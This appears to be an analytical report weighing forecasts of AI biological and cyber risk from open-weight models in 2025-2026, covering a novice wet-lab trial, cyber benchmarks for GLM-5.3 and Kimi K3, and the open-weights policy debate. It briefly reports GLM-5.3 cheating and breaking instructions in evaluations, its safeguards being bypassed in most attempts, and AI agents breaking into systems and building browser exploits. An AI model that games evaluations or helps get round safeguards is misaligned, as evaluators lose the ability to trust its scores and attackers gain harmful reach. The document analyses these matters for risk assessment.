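The best evidence about L comes from a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Righetti was a senior author of this paper too.

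The participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. They had equipment and materials but no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using language models. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, they resemble the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four people (5.2%) in the group with models completed all three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant.

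The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people succeeded, the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

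Still, the result limits how large the effect could be. The same counts give a 95% interval for the difference that runs from about ten percentage points worse to seven points better. Righetti's laboratory threshold requires a gain of ten points, so the mid-2025 models probably fell short of it. The comparison is loose. The trial was easier than his test because it supplied the materials and split the work into separate tasks, but it also allowed less time, eight weeks instead of three months.

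Some results suggested a modest benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

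Judging from the participants' records, the benefit seems to have been small because models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and novices could not spot the errors. The models did give clear instructions for growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on tests such as the VCT. *AI and Biological Risk* reports that Anthropic's own trial of one of them, Claude Opus 4, found that it improved people's written plans for acquiring biological weapons 2.53-fold. A model can apparently do well on a virology test and improve a written plan without helping novices much with laboratory work. This supports the view that passing the VCT indicated less danger than the experts had assumed.

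The trial can't show how much later models help. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology systems make fewer of the sequence errors that held participants back, and that people will get better at using AI. They also warn against treating the result as a worst case, because nobody had adapted the models for the task or connected them to laboratory automation.

Despite its date, the trial is reasonable evidence about the open-weight models of early 2026, though not about Beam or Kimi K3.1 Pro. If open-weight models lag by six to twelve months in capability, they would have matched the models in the trial between about the end of 2025 and the summer of 2026. The safety classifiers were also off, so the conditions were closer to those of a downloaded model than in most earlier studies.

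### Forecasts of the trial

Before the results came out, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the predictions with the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
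| Median of everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult written test, then overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they greatly overestimated how well novices would do at the tasks even without AI.

Participants in the same survey also forecast the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their median was 0.3%, the same as the experts' baseline in the earlier study. When the survey was run, o3 had already passed the virology test. If the earlier conditional forecasts had still held, the median should have been between the superforecasters' 0.7% and the experts' 1.5%. The two surveys had different participants, so the lower median doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. But it is a reason not to quote 1.5% as the experts' current estimate.

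After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and 9 raised them. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Those 15 may also be better judges of the risk of an epidemic, but predicting a trial a few months ahead is a different skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a report on an earlier tournament, treats the link between short-term and longer-term accuracy as an open question.

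Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what would change their estimates. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. This slightly more than doubles the estimate, while Righetti's model gives a sevenfold increase, though from a lower baseline because it leaves out accidents and larger groups. The forecasters' estimate would rise by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.9 in Righetti's model.

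The forecasters expected a success rate of only 7% with models if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These predictions are easy to score because they have a specific measure and date, but someone would have to pay for the trial.

### Four dated thresholds

*AI and Biological Risk* defines four thresholds of danger, according to whether AI helps experts or novices and whether the weapon is known or new, and gives a median predicted date for each.

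| AI can help | Forecast | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts obtain and use known weapons | Already passed in 2025 | OpenAI had reported in its system card for o3 that the model could help experts plan to reproduce a known threat |
| Novices obtain and use known weapons | Late 2025 | OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as reaching this level in July 2025, and Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching it in September 2026 |
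| Experts develop new weapons | Late 2026 | Anthropic judged in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached this level |
| Novices develop new weapons | Early 2028 | Not yet due |

The forecast for novices and known weapons falls between the two dates, so it looks accurate if the companies' precautionary classifications count as evidence. A judge who required evidence from human participants would have to leave the forecast unresolved.

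The forecast for new weapons is probably somewhat early, although late 2026 is not quite over and Anthropic's judgement covers only its own model. The author based the date on the length of software tasks that AI can complete, reasoning that a system that reliably finished eight-hour tasks could do much of an expert's work. The author also called this a very weak proxy for skill in biology. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. If Anthropic is right, models met the proxy before they had the capability it was meant to indicate, as may also have happened with the virology test.

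The post adds that open-weight models had probably already passed the lowest threshold, but its dates are for AI in general. The author also asks what "significant support" means, and the company thresholds are similarly unclear.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from the survey's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

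The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens, there is a 25% chance it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance it happens by 2035. For experts, this implies roughly a 15% overall chance by 2031. Most forecasters expected the event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and fewer mentioned people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

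Experts also estimated the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2030 was 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. By 2050, the figures were 1% and 5%. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. This is a much broader condition than a score on a virology test, so these estimates can't be used to check the 2025 ones. They also don't separate open-weight models from closed ones.

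The most relevant question for open weights was when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Experts gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because both models had already been released. The distinction between restricting a release and restricting access afterwards matters more for open weights, because no order can recall them once they are public.

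## The cyber threshold of 2026 and the lag of open-weight models

Testing whether AI helps a novice make a virus takes months, because people have to work in a laboratory. Hacking ability is much quicker to measure, because a researcher can give a model flawed software, see whether it breaks in, and repeat the test with every new release. Cyber is also where an open-weight model has come closest to meeting the condition in the restriction side's warnings, because two closed models released in April 2026 gave people a specific level to warn about.

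### The April level

Anthropic announced the first of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. (An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to do something its owner did not intend, such as reading private files.) Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through its Project Glasswing programme, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. The second model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

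People soon began to warn about what would happen if such a model got out, and *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collected some of the warnings. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said that if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster". Anthropic wrote that such capabilities would spread before long and that the fallout "could be severe". That month, Lambert summarised in *Interconnects* a version specifically about open weights, which was that digital infrastructure would not be ready in time for an open-weight model like Mythos.

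These warnings have no deadline, and "disaster" and "severe" are as vague as the language used in 2023. But the threshold is much clearer than "sufficiently capable", since anyone with access to Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 can run the same test on that model and an open-weight one and compare the scores. It is still unclear which test to use, because finding a flaw, turning it into a working exploit and carrying an attack through a whole network are different skills, and a model can catch up in one long before the others.

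### The lag in July

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which is from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). For each, AISI looked for a closed model with about the same results and counted the months between the two releases.

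It used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks on particular skills, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen tasks suited people with a technical background and little security experience, while eight required more than ten years in the field. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

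The other kind was the cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", starts with the attacker already inside a company's network and has 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates the full attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

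AISI therefore estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The estimate uses the best open-weight model on each test, and individual models can lag further. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been among the best at cyber tasks.

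CAISI, the US testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2 matched different older closed models depending on the area tested. Its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, while its overall capabilities were closer to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The lag was thus about four months in cyber and six months overall, so a forecaster should not use the lag in one area as an estimate for another.

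AISI cautioned that its ranges have no human defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off alarms. It had only a few ranges, so it considered them weaker evidence than the short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly. Most importantly for a forecast, the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April. AISI called the April jump one of the largest it had seen, and said it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat it.

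The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help with a step the model completes occasionally, but not with one it can never complete.

### Kimi K3

In July, UK AISI and CAISI also measured how far Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed models. The US models' average exploit score comes from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*.

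| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit development (ExploitBench) | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full code execution, out of 41 tasks | not given | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model is given each flaw and has to build an exploit in stages. It starts by crashing the program, then reads and changes the program's memory, and finally runs any code the attacker chooses. This last stage, full code execution, lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% by completing earlier stages but never reached the last one.

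Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which the average of 17 steps does not show. The two best closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. One success in ten may be enough for a criminal with many possible victims, provided the nine failures don't alert anyone.

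The comparison was with the best US models of July. Some of these may have been newer and stronger than those of April, so Kimi K3 may have been closer to the April level than the table suggests. But it had not acquired the ability that made Mythos Preview notable, since it produced no finished exploit on these tests.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may explain the gap. A US official had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. If open-weight developers rely on distillation, they would struggle to copy closed-model skills that are withheld from the public, and the lag in cyber could grow.

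### A prediction with a date

If AISI's estimate of the lag is right, an open-weight model would reach the April 2026 level between August and November. Other estimates give different dates.

| Estimate of the lag | April level due |
|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks: 4 months | August 2026 |
| AISI, ranges: just under 7 months | November 2026 |
| AISI, models of 2025: 6 to 10 months | October 2026 to February 2027 |

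The calculation assumes that open-weight developers copy a large jump as quickly as they copy ordinary progress. AISI declined to assume this, although MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reports AISI's warning that open models could soon have cyber capabilities similar to those of Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber. The prediction is therefore an extrapolation from AISI's figures, and AISI should not lose credit if the prediction fails.

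AISI and CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on more than bug-finding and put it at the level of frontier models in February. Some people thought the gap had closed before the window opened, and SecureWorld's *Alert* announced that the model had "just matched Mythos on bug-finding".

### GLM-5.3

The strongest candidate is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in mid-August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made the model entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. Because it was so much better at finding and exploiting flaws, the company wanted to test its safety before releasing the weights. The weights were public by mid-September, about five months after Mythos Preview.

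GLM-5.3 had caught up at finding flaws. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test based on flaws in real software. Anthropic's Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, scored 83.8%. Z.ai and its partners also used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) adds that some of these flaws were about 40 years old, but that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security tests.

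GLM-5.3 became much better at building exploits but did not clearly catch up with the leading US models. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, about halfway between Kimi K3 and the July average for those US models. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to develop exploits had more than doubled since GLM-5.2, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports.

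Longer attacks were harder for GLM-5.3, which completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though still behind the leading models. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model also broke instructions in separate evaluations. Evaluators should therefore check how it got its answers before they trust a score, although rule-breaking wouldn't put off an attacker.

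Epoch AI combines results like these into an index of cyber capability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 ranks highest among open-weight models and matches the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August, those are the closed models of January or February, before the April jump.

| Skill | GLM-5.3 | Compared with | April level reached? |
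|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | 84.5% on CyberGym | Mythos 5, 83.8% | Yes |
| Building exploits | 54.4% on ExploitBench | Leading US models of July, 76% | Not shown |
| Multi-stage attacks | 3 of 13 at least once | Leading models, which did better | Not shown |
| Overall index | Highest open-weight model | Closed models 6 to 7 months older | Probably not |

Yet both sides have treated the threshold as crossed. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wrote on 29 September that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". Lambert, who had criticised the April warnings, wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold "by all measures". Anthropic's opinion carries weight because it can run the same tests on both models. It wants rules for powerful open-weight models, which gives it a reason to emphasise the danger, but it also has a commercial reason not to announce that a competitor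 is giving away something comparable to its best product.

If "the April level" means a kind of ability, the table and these statements are compatible, and the prediction came true in good time. Mythos Preview was new because it could build complete exploits by itself, and GLM-5.3 can do that too. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 did so against six recent versions of the Firefox browser. If the level means equal performance in all areas, the prediction had not been confirmed by the end of November, because the public results don't show that GLM-5.3 reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November with some of its hacking skill deliberately removed, may be stronger than GLM-5.3, however.

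A model's abilities also depend on the software around it. The consultancy Booz Allen tested nine US and nine Chinese models and published their scores in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026) reports that in the original ranking Claude Mythos came first with 80 points, Grok-4.5 came second with 49, and Claude Sonnet scored 13. But Sonnet performed about as well as Mythos when the testers connected it to an attack harness, software that links a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task through a long attack. An open-weight model with a good harness might therefore have matched Mythos Preview's results before August. A cyber threshold should specify the harness as well as the score.

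Booz Allen also forecast that most of the other 17 models would reach Mythos's level within six months, or by about March 2027. Only eight of the 17 are American, so "most" would have to include at least one Chinese model, though not necessarily an open-weight one. Scoring the forecast also requires a rule for counting successor models, because a released model doesn't improve by itself.

### Recorded flaws and attacks

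If the weaker reading of the threshold is right, the year in which the outcome should appear began around September 2026. Many new security flaws were discovered in the first three months. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that the number recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

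The percentage of recorded flaws that attackers exploited held steady, but many more flaws were recorded in 2026. A rate of 1.4% means attackers exploited about 1,400 of that year's flaws, compared with fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. If those figures are right, the number of exploited flaws at least doubled.

This is still weak evidence about open weights. Most of 2026 had passed before GLM-5.3's weights were public, and defenders using closed models found many of the flaws. The count of exploited flaws also doesn't measure how much damage each one caused. Monthly figures from before and after September would be more useful, especially if they separately counted flaws that attackers used before a fix was available.

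In October, several critical flaws in widely used software became public in quick succession, and people began talking about "Black October". Lambert mentions the PHP2Shell flaws, others in GitLab, a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and a report that emergency response teams were under strain. The timing fits a warning about GLM-5.3. But a published flaw is often a success for whoever found it first, and Lambert notes that cryptocurrency companies were losing money to hackers long before this.

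The documented attacks that relied most heavily on AI, of which Booz Allen lists three, do not clearly involve open weights either. Anthropic reported in late 2025 that spies had used its closed model Claude to run most of a hacking campaign. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In mid-August, suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen does not say which model they used, but the attack came before the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

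None of these public accounts links a serious attack to an open-weight model. This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because these attacks are hard to trace.

In early October, Lambert drew the stronger conclusion that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month without much visible change. But a leak in April would have given attackers the model at the same time as defenders. By September, defenders had spent five months using Mythos Preview to look for flaws, and the warnings had been that infrastructure would not be ready in time. The quiet month after September is therefore weak evidence about April, and might even be a sign that the delay helped. By 30 October, Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

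### The argument for wide access

Joshua Saxe, who founded Meta's team for testing the cyber capabilities of advanced models, has made one of the most detailed cases that wide access helps defenders. His *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) starts from the fact that a model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders, who can then fix them before release. The outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders adopt the models faster and use them better.

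Saxe expects defenders to win that race because they far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software that attackers want to break into. Defenders are already losing, so they also have more to gain from AI than skilled attackers do. A skilled team can already get into almost any organisation with traditional methods, as companies find out when they hire people to try.

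His main evidence is that models have been able to write convincing fraudulent messages for years without transforming crime. In July he wrote that attackers were using AI for reconnaissance, phishing and help with code, but that the crisis "restrictionists imply should already be here" had not come.

Saxe thinks limits on closed models mostly hurt defenders, since attackers avoid services where the developer can watch and block them. He accepts that stronger American open-weight models would help some attackers, but he thinks it would be more dangerous for most of the world's democracies to run their servers with models that China indirectly controls. He also doubts that the US and China could agree to stop cyber capabilities from spreading.

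Z.ai similarly argues, according to Baptista and Chen, that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too, instead of depending on a few closed-model companies. Open models may have given defenders this kind of access after the Hugging Face attack, which *When guardrails go wrong*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites as an example of open models making cyber defence easier.

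In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe says open-weight models will let attackers find unknown flaws "in the shadows" and run long frauds with little human help. He disagrees with the restriction side mostly about the remedy. He wants organisations to use AI to fix ordinary weaknesses quickly, such as out-of-date software and accounts protected only by a password.

But in July, the best open-weight model that AISI had tested was at the February level, so the absence of a crisis that he cites is not evidence against a warning about models at the April level. It is evidence against any claim that earlier models were enough to cause one.

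### The argument that attackers gain more

Saxe's point about skilled attackers can also support the other side. If a good team can already break into almost any organisation, the number of good teams is one of the main limits on how many organisations are attacked. A model that carries out most of an attack by itself could remove that limit. Total harm could then rise sharply even though the best teams would gain little from AI, because everyone else would gain a great deal.

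This is roughly what Western security agencies fear. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a joint warning in June from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. Uren takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep these capabilities out of the wrong hands, which is also Saxe's premise.

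Fasano and colleagues argue that missing safeguards make the problem worse. Z.ai had given GLM-5.3 several layers of protection, but simple techniques bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards. The researchers conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though they acknowledge that it also helps defenders. The comparison with Claude shows how much safeguards on a closed service can matter, but not that better safeguards would have helped after GLM-5.3's weights were released.

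The best evidence on the race itself comes from Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI, who studied the "patch gap". When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, the fix appears in the browser's public code before most users receive the update. Until then, an attacker can read the fix, work out what was wrong and attack people who still have the old version, which used to take considerable skill.

GLM-5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October when Ament and colleagues gave it only the information that was public when each version came out. Anyone who visited a web page the model had built could lose files from their computer without clicking on anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. None of the companies providing access to the model, including Z.ai, blocked the work.

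The result weakens one part of Saxe's argument, because repairing flaws faster does not help everyone if attackers also learn about each flaw from its published repair. But the $1,000 figure understates the cost of the experiment. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total, including on building a realistic test environment. They also spent about $100,000 attacking Chrome without success. The recent Firefox attacks also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. As Lambert points out, an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

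Finding flaws has also been faster than repairing them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Some repairs may take time, and others may never reach the machines that need them. A security specialist in SecureWorld raises the second concern about cameras, door controls and heating systems, which their owners seldom update and often don't know they have.

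So Saxe's case is strongest for a large company that can check its own code and update its own machines, and weakest for a small hospital with old equipment, which means each side could be right about a different kind of victim.

### The year to September 2027

Neither Saxe nor the people who warned about Mythos give a dated forecast, but their arguments lead to different predictions about the year after GLM-5.3's weights became public.

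| What to watch | If Saxe is right | If the warnings are right |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit | Stays near 1.4% or falls | Rises clearly above 1.4% |
| Published repairs | Usually reach users before an attack does | Often lead to attacks before users have updated |
| Attackers | Mostly existing groups, working faster | Many new groups without expert hackers |
| Damage | Follows the earlier trend | Breaks sharply from it, with severe disruption to important services |

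The table omits the total number of recorded flaws because both sides expect it to rise. The share of flaws that are exploited is imperfect too, because it will fall if defenders record a huge number of minor flaws, even while attackers do more damage. Anyone using it should also count the exploited flaws.

The first row favoured Saxe in mid-November, although the count of exploited flaws did not. The second is more worrying for him, since Ament and colleagues have shown that an open-weight model can attack a major browser before its users receive a fix. But they did this in a test, and Mozilla and Google now update their browsers every week. A better test of Saxe's argument than attacks on Firefox will be whether criminals can do the same to software that is updated twice a year.

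## The July 2026 open letter and how each side's claims had changed

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that within a day the model had replaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a popular leaderboard for front-end coding, which no Chinese model had done before. That month, while UK and US government evaluators were testing how well Kimi K3 could hack, people in Washington and Silicon Valley were arguing about whether American companies should be free to use it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering action against open-weight models, including sanctions on Chinese developers that it accused of distilling American models. Some officials reportedly wanted to stop US companies from using any Chinese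 open-weight models.

On 24 July, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and 22 other organisations published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X, according to Fortune (2026). Google and OpenAI held back at first but signed over the weekend. The letter had 77 signatories when Amodei replied on 27 July, according to PPC Land (2026), and 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of using safety to protect its business.

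### The letter and the reply, claim by claim

The table sets the signatories' main claims beside the reply that Anthropic published under Amodei's name.

| Claim in the letter | Can anyone test it? | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers control | Yes, now | Agrees, but limits the point about competition to "some use cases" |
| Developers cannot control weights after release | Already established | Agrees |
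| Wide scrutiny helps researchers find flaws and build safeguards | Yes, now | Doubts that it always does |
| Defenders need models comparable to the attackers' | Yes, but the letter names no measure | Thinks attackers are at least as likely to gain more |
| Relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure | Yes, whenever a closed model fails | None |
| Premature restrictions stifle competition or drive innovation overseas | Only if a government adopts them | Opposes a ban, and agrees that one would shield US companies |
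| Targeted laws should deal with unlawful copying of closed models | No, it is a recommendation | Agrees, and wants a crackdown on "industrial-scale" distillation |
| Protections should respond to "real and demonstrated harms" | No, it is a recommendation | Wants mandatory tests before release |

Only the claim about premature restrictions depends on something that has not happened. The claim about defenders is also conditional on "a world where cybersecurity attackers use advanced AI", but attackers already use it.

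Amodei and the signatories both predict that banning US businesses from using open-weight models would, in Amodei's words, "protect US AI companies from competition". He adds that this has never been his goal, and that a ban would not stop misuse because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". If the US government had adopted this ban and competition had fallen, both sides' predictions would have been correct.

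Each side also argued against a stronger position than the other had taken. Amodei rejected the idea that open weights "necessarily" (his word) make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access "necessarily" favours defenders. The signatories had written that openness "may be one of the most important paths" to safety. They insisted that prohibiting open weights was not the right response to the risks, but Amodei had not proposed a prohibition.

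Amodei also makes predictions in his reply, and two are fairly easy to test. He writes that China cannot build more powerful models than the US without US chips. A Chinese model would refute this if it was trained on Chinese chips and beat the best American models, provided people had agreed beforehand on how to compare them. He also writes that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but cannot make them equal or superior. Kimi K3's first place on one coding leaderboard is weak evidence against this, though it was well behind the leading US models in cyber capability.

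The main disagreement is about when to act. Suppose evaluators find that an open-weight model can break into a widely used browser, but no criminal has yet used it to do so. Amodei would want that finding taken into account before the weights are released. The signatories favour evaluation and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but they want protections to follow "demonstrated" harm and do not explain whether a test result would qualify. Waiting for real victims is riskier with open weights than with a closed service because, as the signatories concede, nobody can take the weights back.

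Amodei's proposal would not ban open weights as a category, but the releases it stops at the highest levels of capability could be mostly open-weight, a consequence he mentions only briefly. A closed model can pass a safety test with the help of filters and monitoring, while an open-weight model has to pass the same test without them. He accepts that guardrails are very difficult to apply to open-weight models, and points to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules as a possible remedy. According to a Fortune headline (2026), Sacks said in August that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. The open side's oldest objection is to this kind of licensing.

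### The prediction that restrictions would concentrate power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, responded in his July 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* to a proposal that governments set standards for developing the most capable models and perhaps license the developers. Howard compared such models to general-purpose computers. A developer cannot guarantee what people will do with one, so in his view a rule meant to make models safe during development would end up restricting who may have the full model. A few companies and governments would keep it, and everyone else would get a limited product. If AI then became very powerful, those few would have an advantage that nobody else could keep in check.

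Howard used "dislightenment" to mean a reversal of the Enlightenment, when knowledge and power spread beyond a small elite. He thought strict licensing would end up "concentrating power in unsustainable ways", and preferred rules on what people use AI for and what developers disclose.

Mozilla published a joint statement on openness that October, the day before the UK's AI Safety Summit. The first signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. They wrote that "the wrong kind of regulation can lead to concentrations of power" and harm competition. The word "wrong" makes this claim hard to disprove, as "premature" does for the claim in the 2026 letter.

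Neither text gives a deadline or a measure of concentration, which could mean a few companies' share of the market, the number of developers close to the frontier, or a government's power over its citizens. These may not change together. Howard's prediction also applies only if governments restrict the models and AI becomes powerful enough for exclusive control to matter. The second condition is close to the restriction side's threshold, since a model that would be dangerous if everyone had it would also give a great advantage to a few people with exclusive control.

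No government placed a general restriction on open-weight models, so the first condition was not met. NTIA advised in 2024 against restricting weights, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Biden's export rule exempted open-weight models. Under de Finetti's rule, a conditional prediction is called off if its condition is not met, so the 2023 predictions count as neither right nor wrong. The restriction side's warnings also could not be scored while no open-weight model had reached the capability level they were about.

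But the two conditions come about differently. Developers keep improving their models, so the restriction side can expect a threshold to be crossed eventually unless someone intervenes. The open side's condition is met only if it loses the political argument, so each time it persuades a government not to restrict open weights, it also postpones the test of what it predicted restrictions would do.

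Howard and Mozilla also implied that power would stay more dispersed if weights stayed free. There is some evidence on this, because weights have stayed free since 2023. Lambert found that Chinese open-weight models have overtaken Western ones, and Axios reports that Kimi K3 approached frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, so there is a good deal of competition among developers.

The evidence about users is more mixed. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that running the most capable open models at full capacity can require hardware worth millions of dollars. So most people will use such a model through somebody else's servers, even though its weights are free. They can at least choose between several hosts, which they can't do with a closed model unless its developer agrees. Freedom to release weights seems to have kept more developers competing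 without giving many people a frontier model they can run themselves.

### Washington's order against Claude Fable 5

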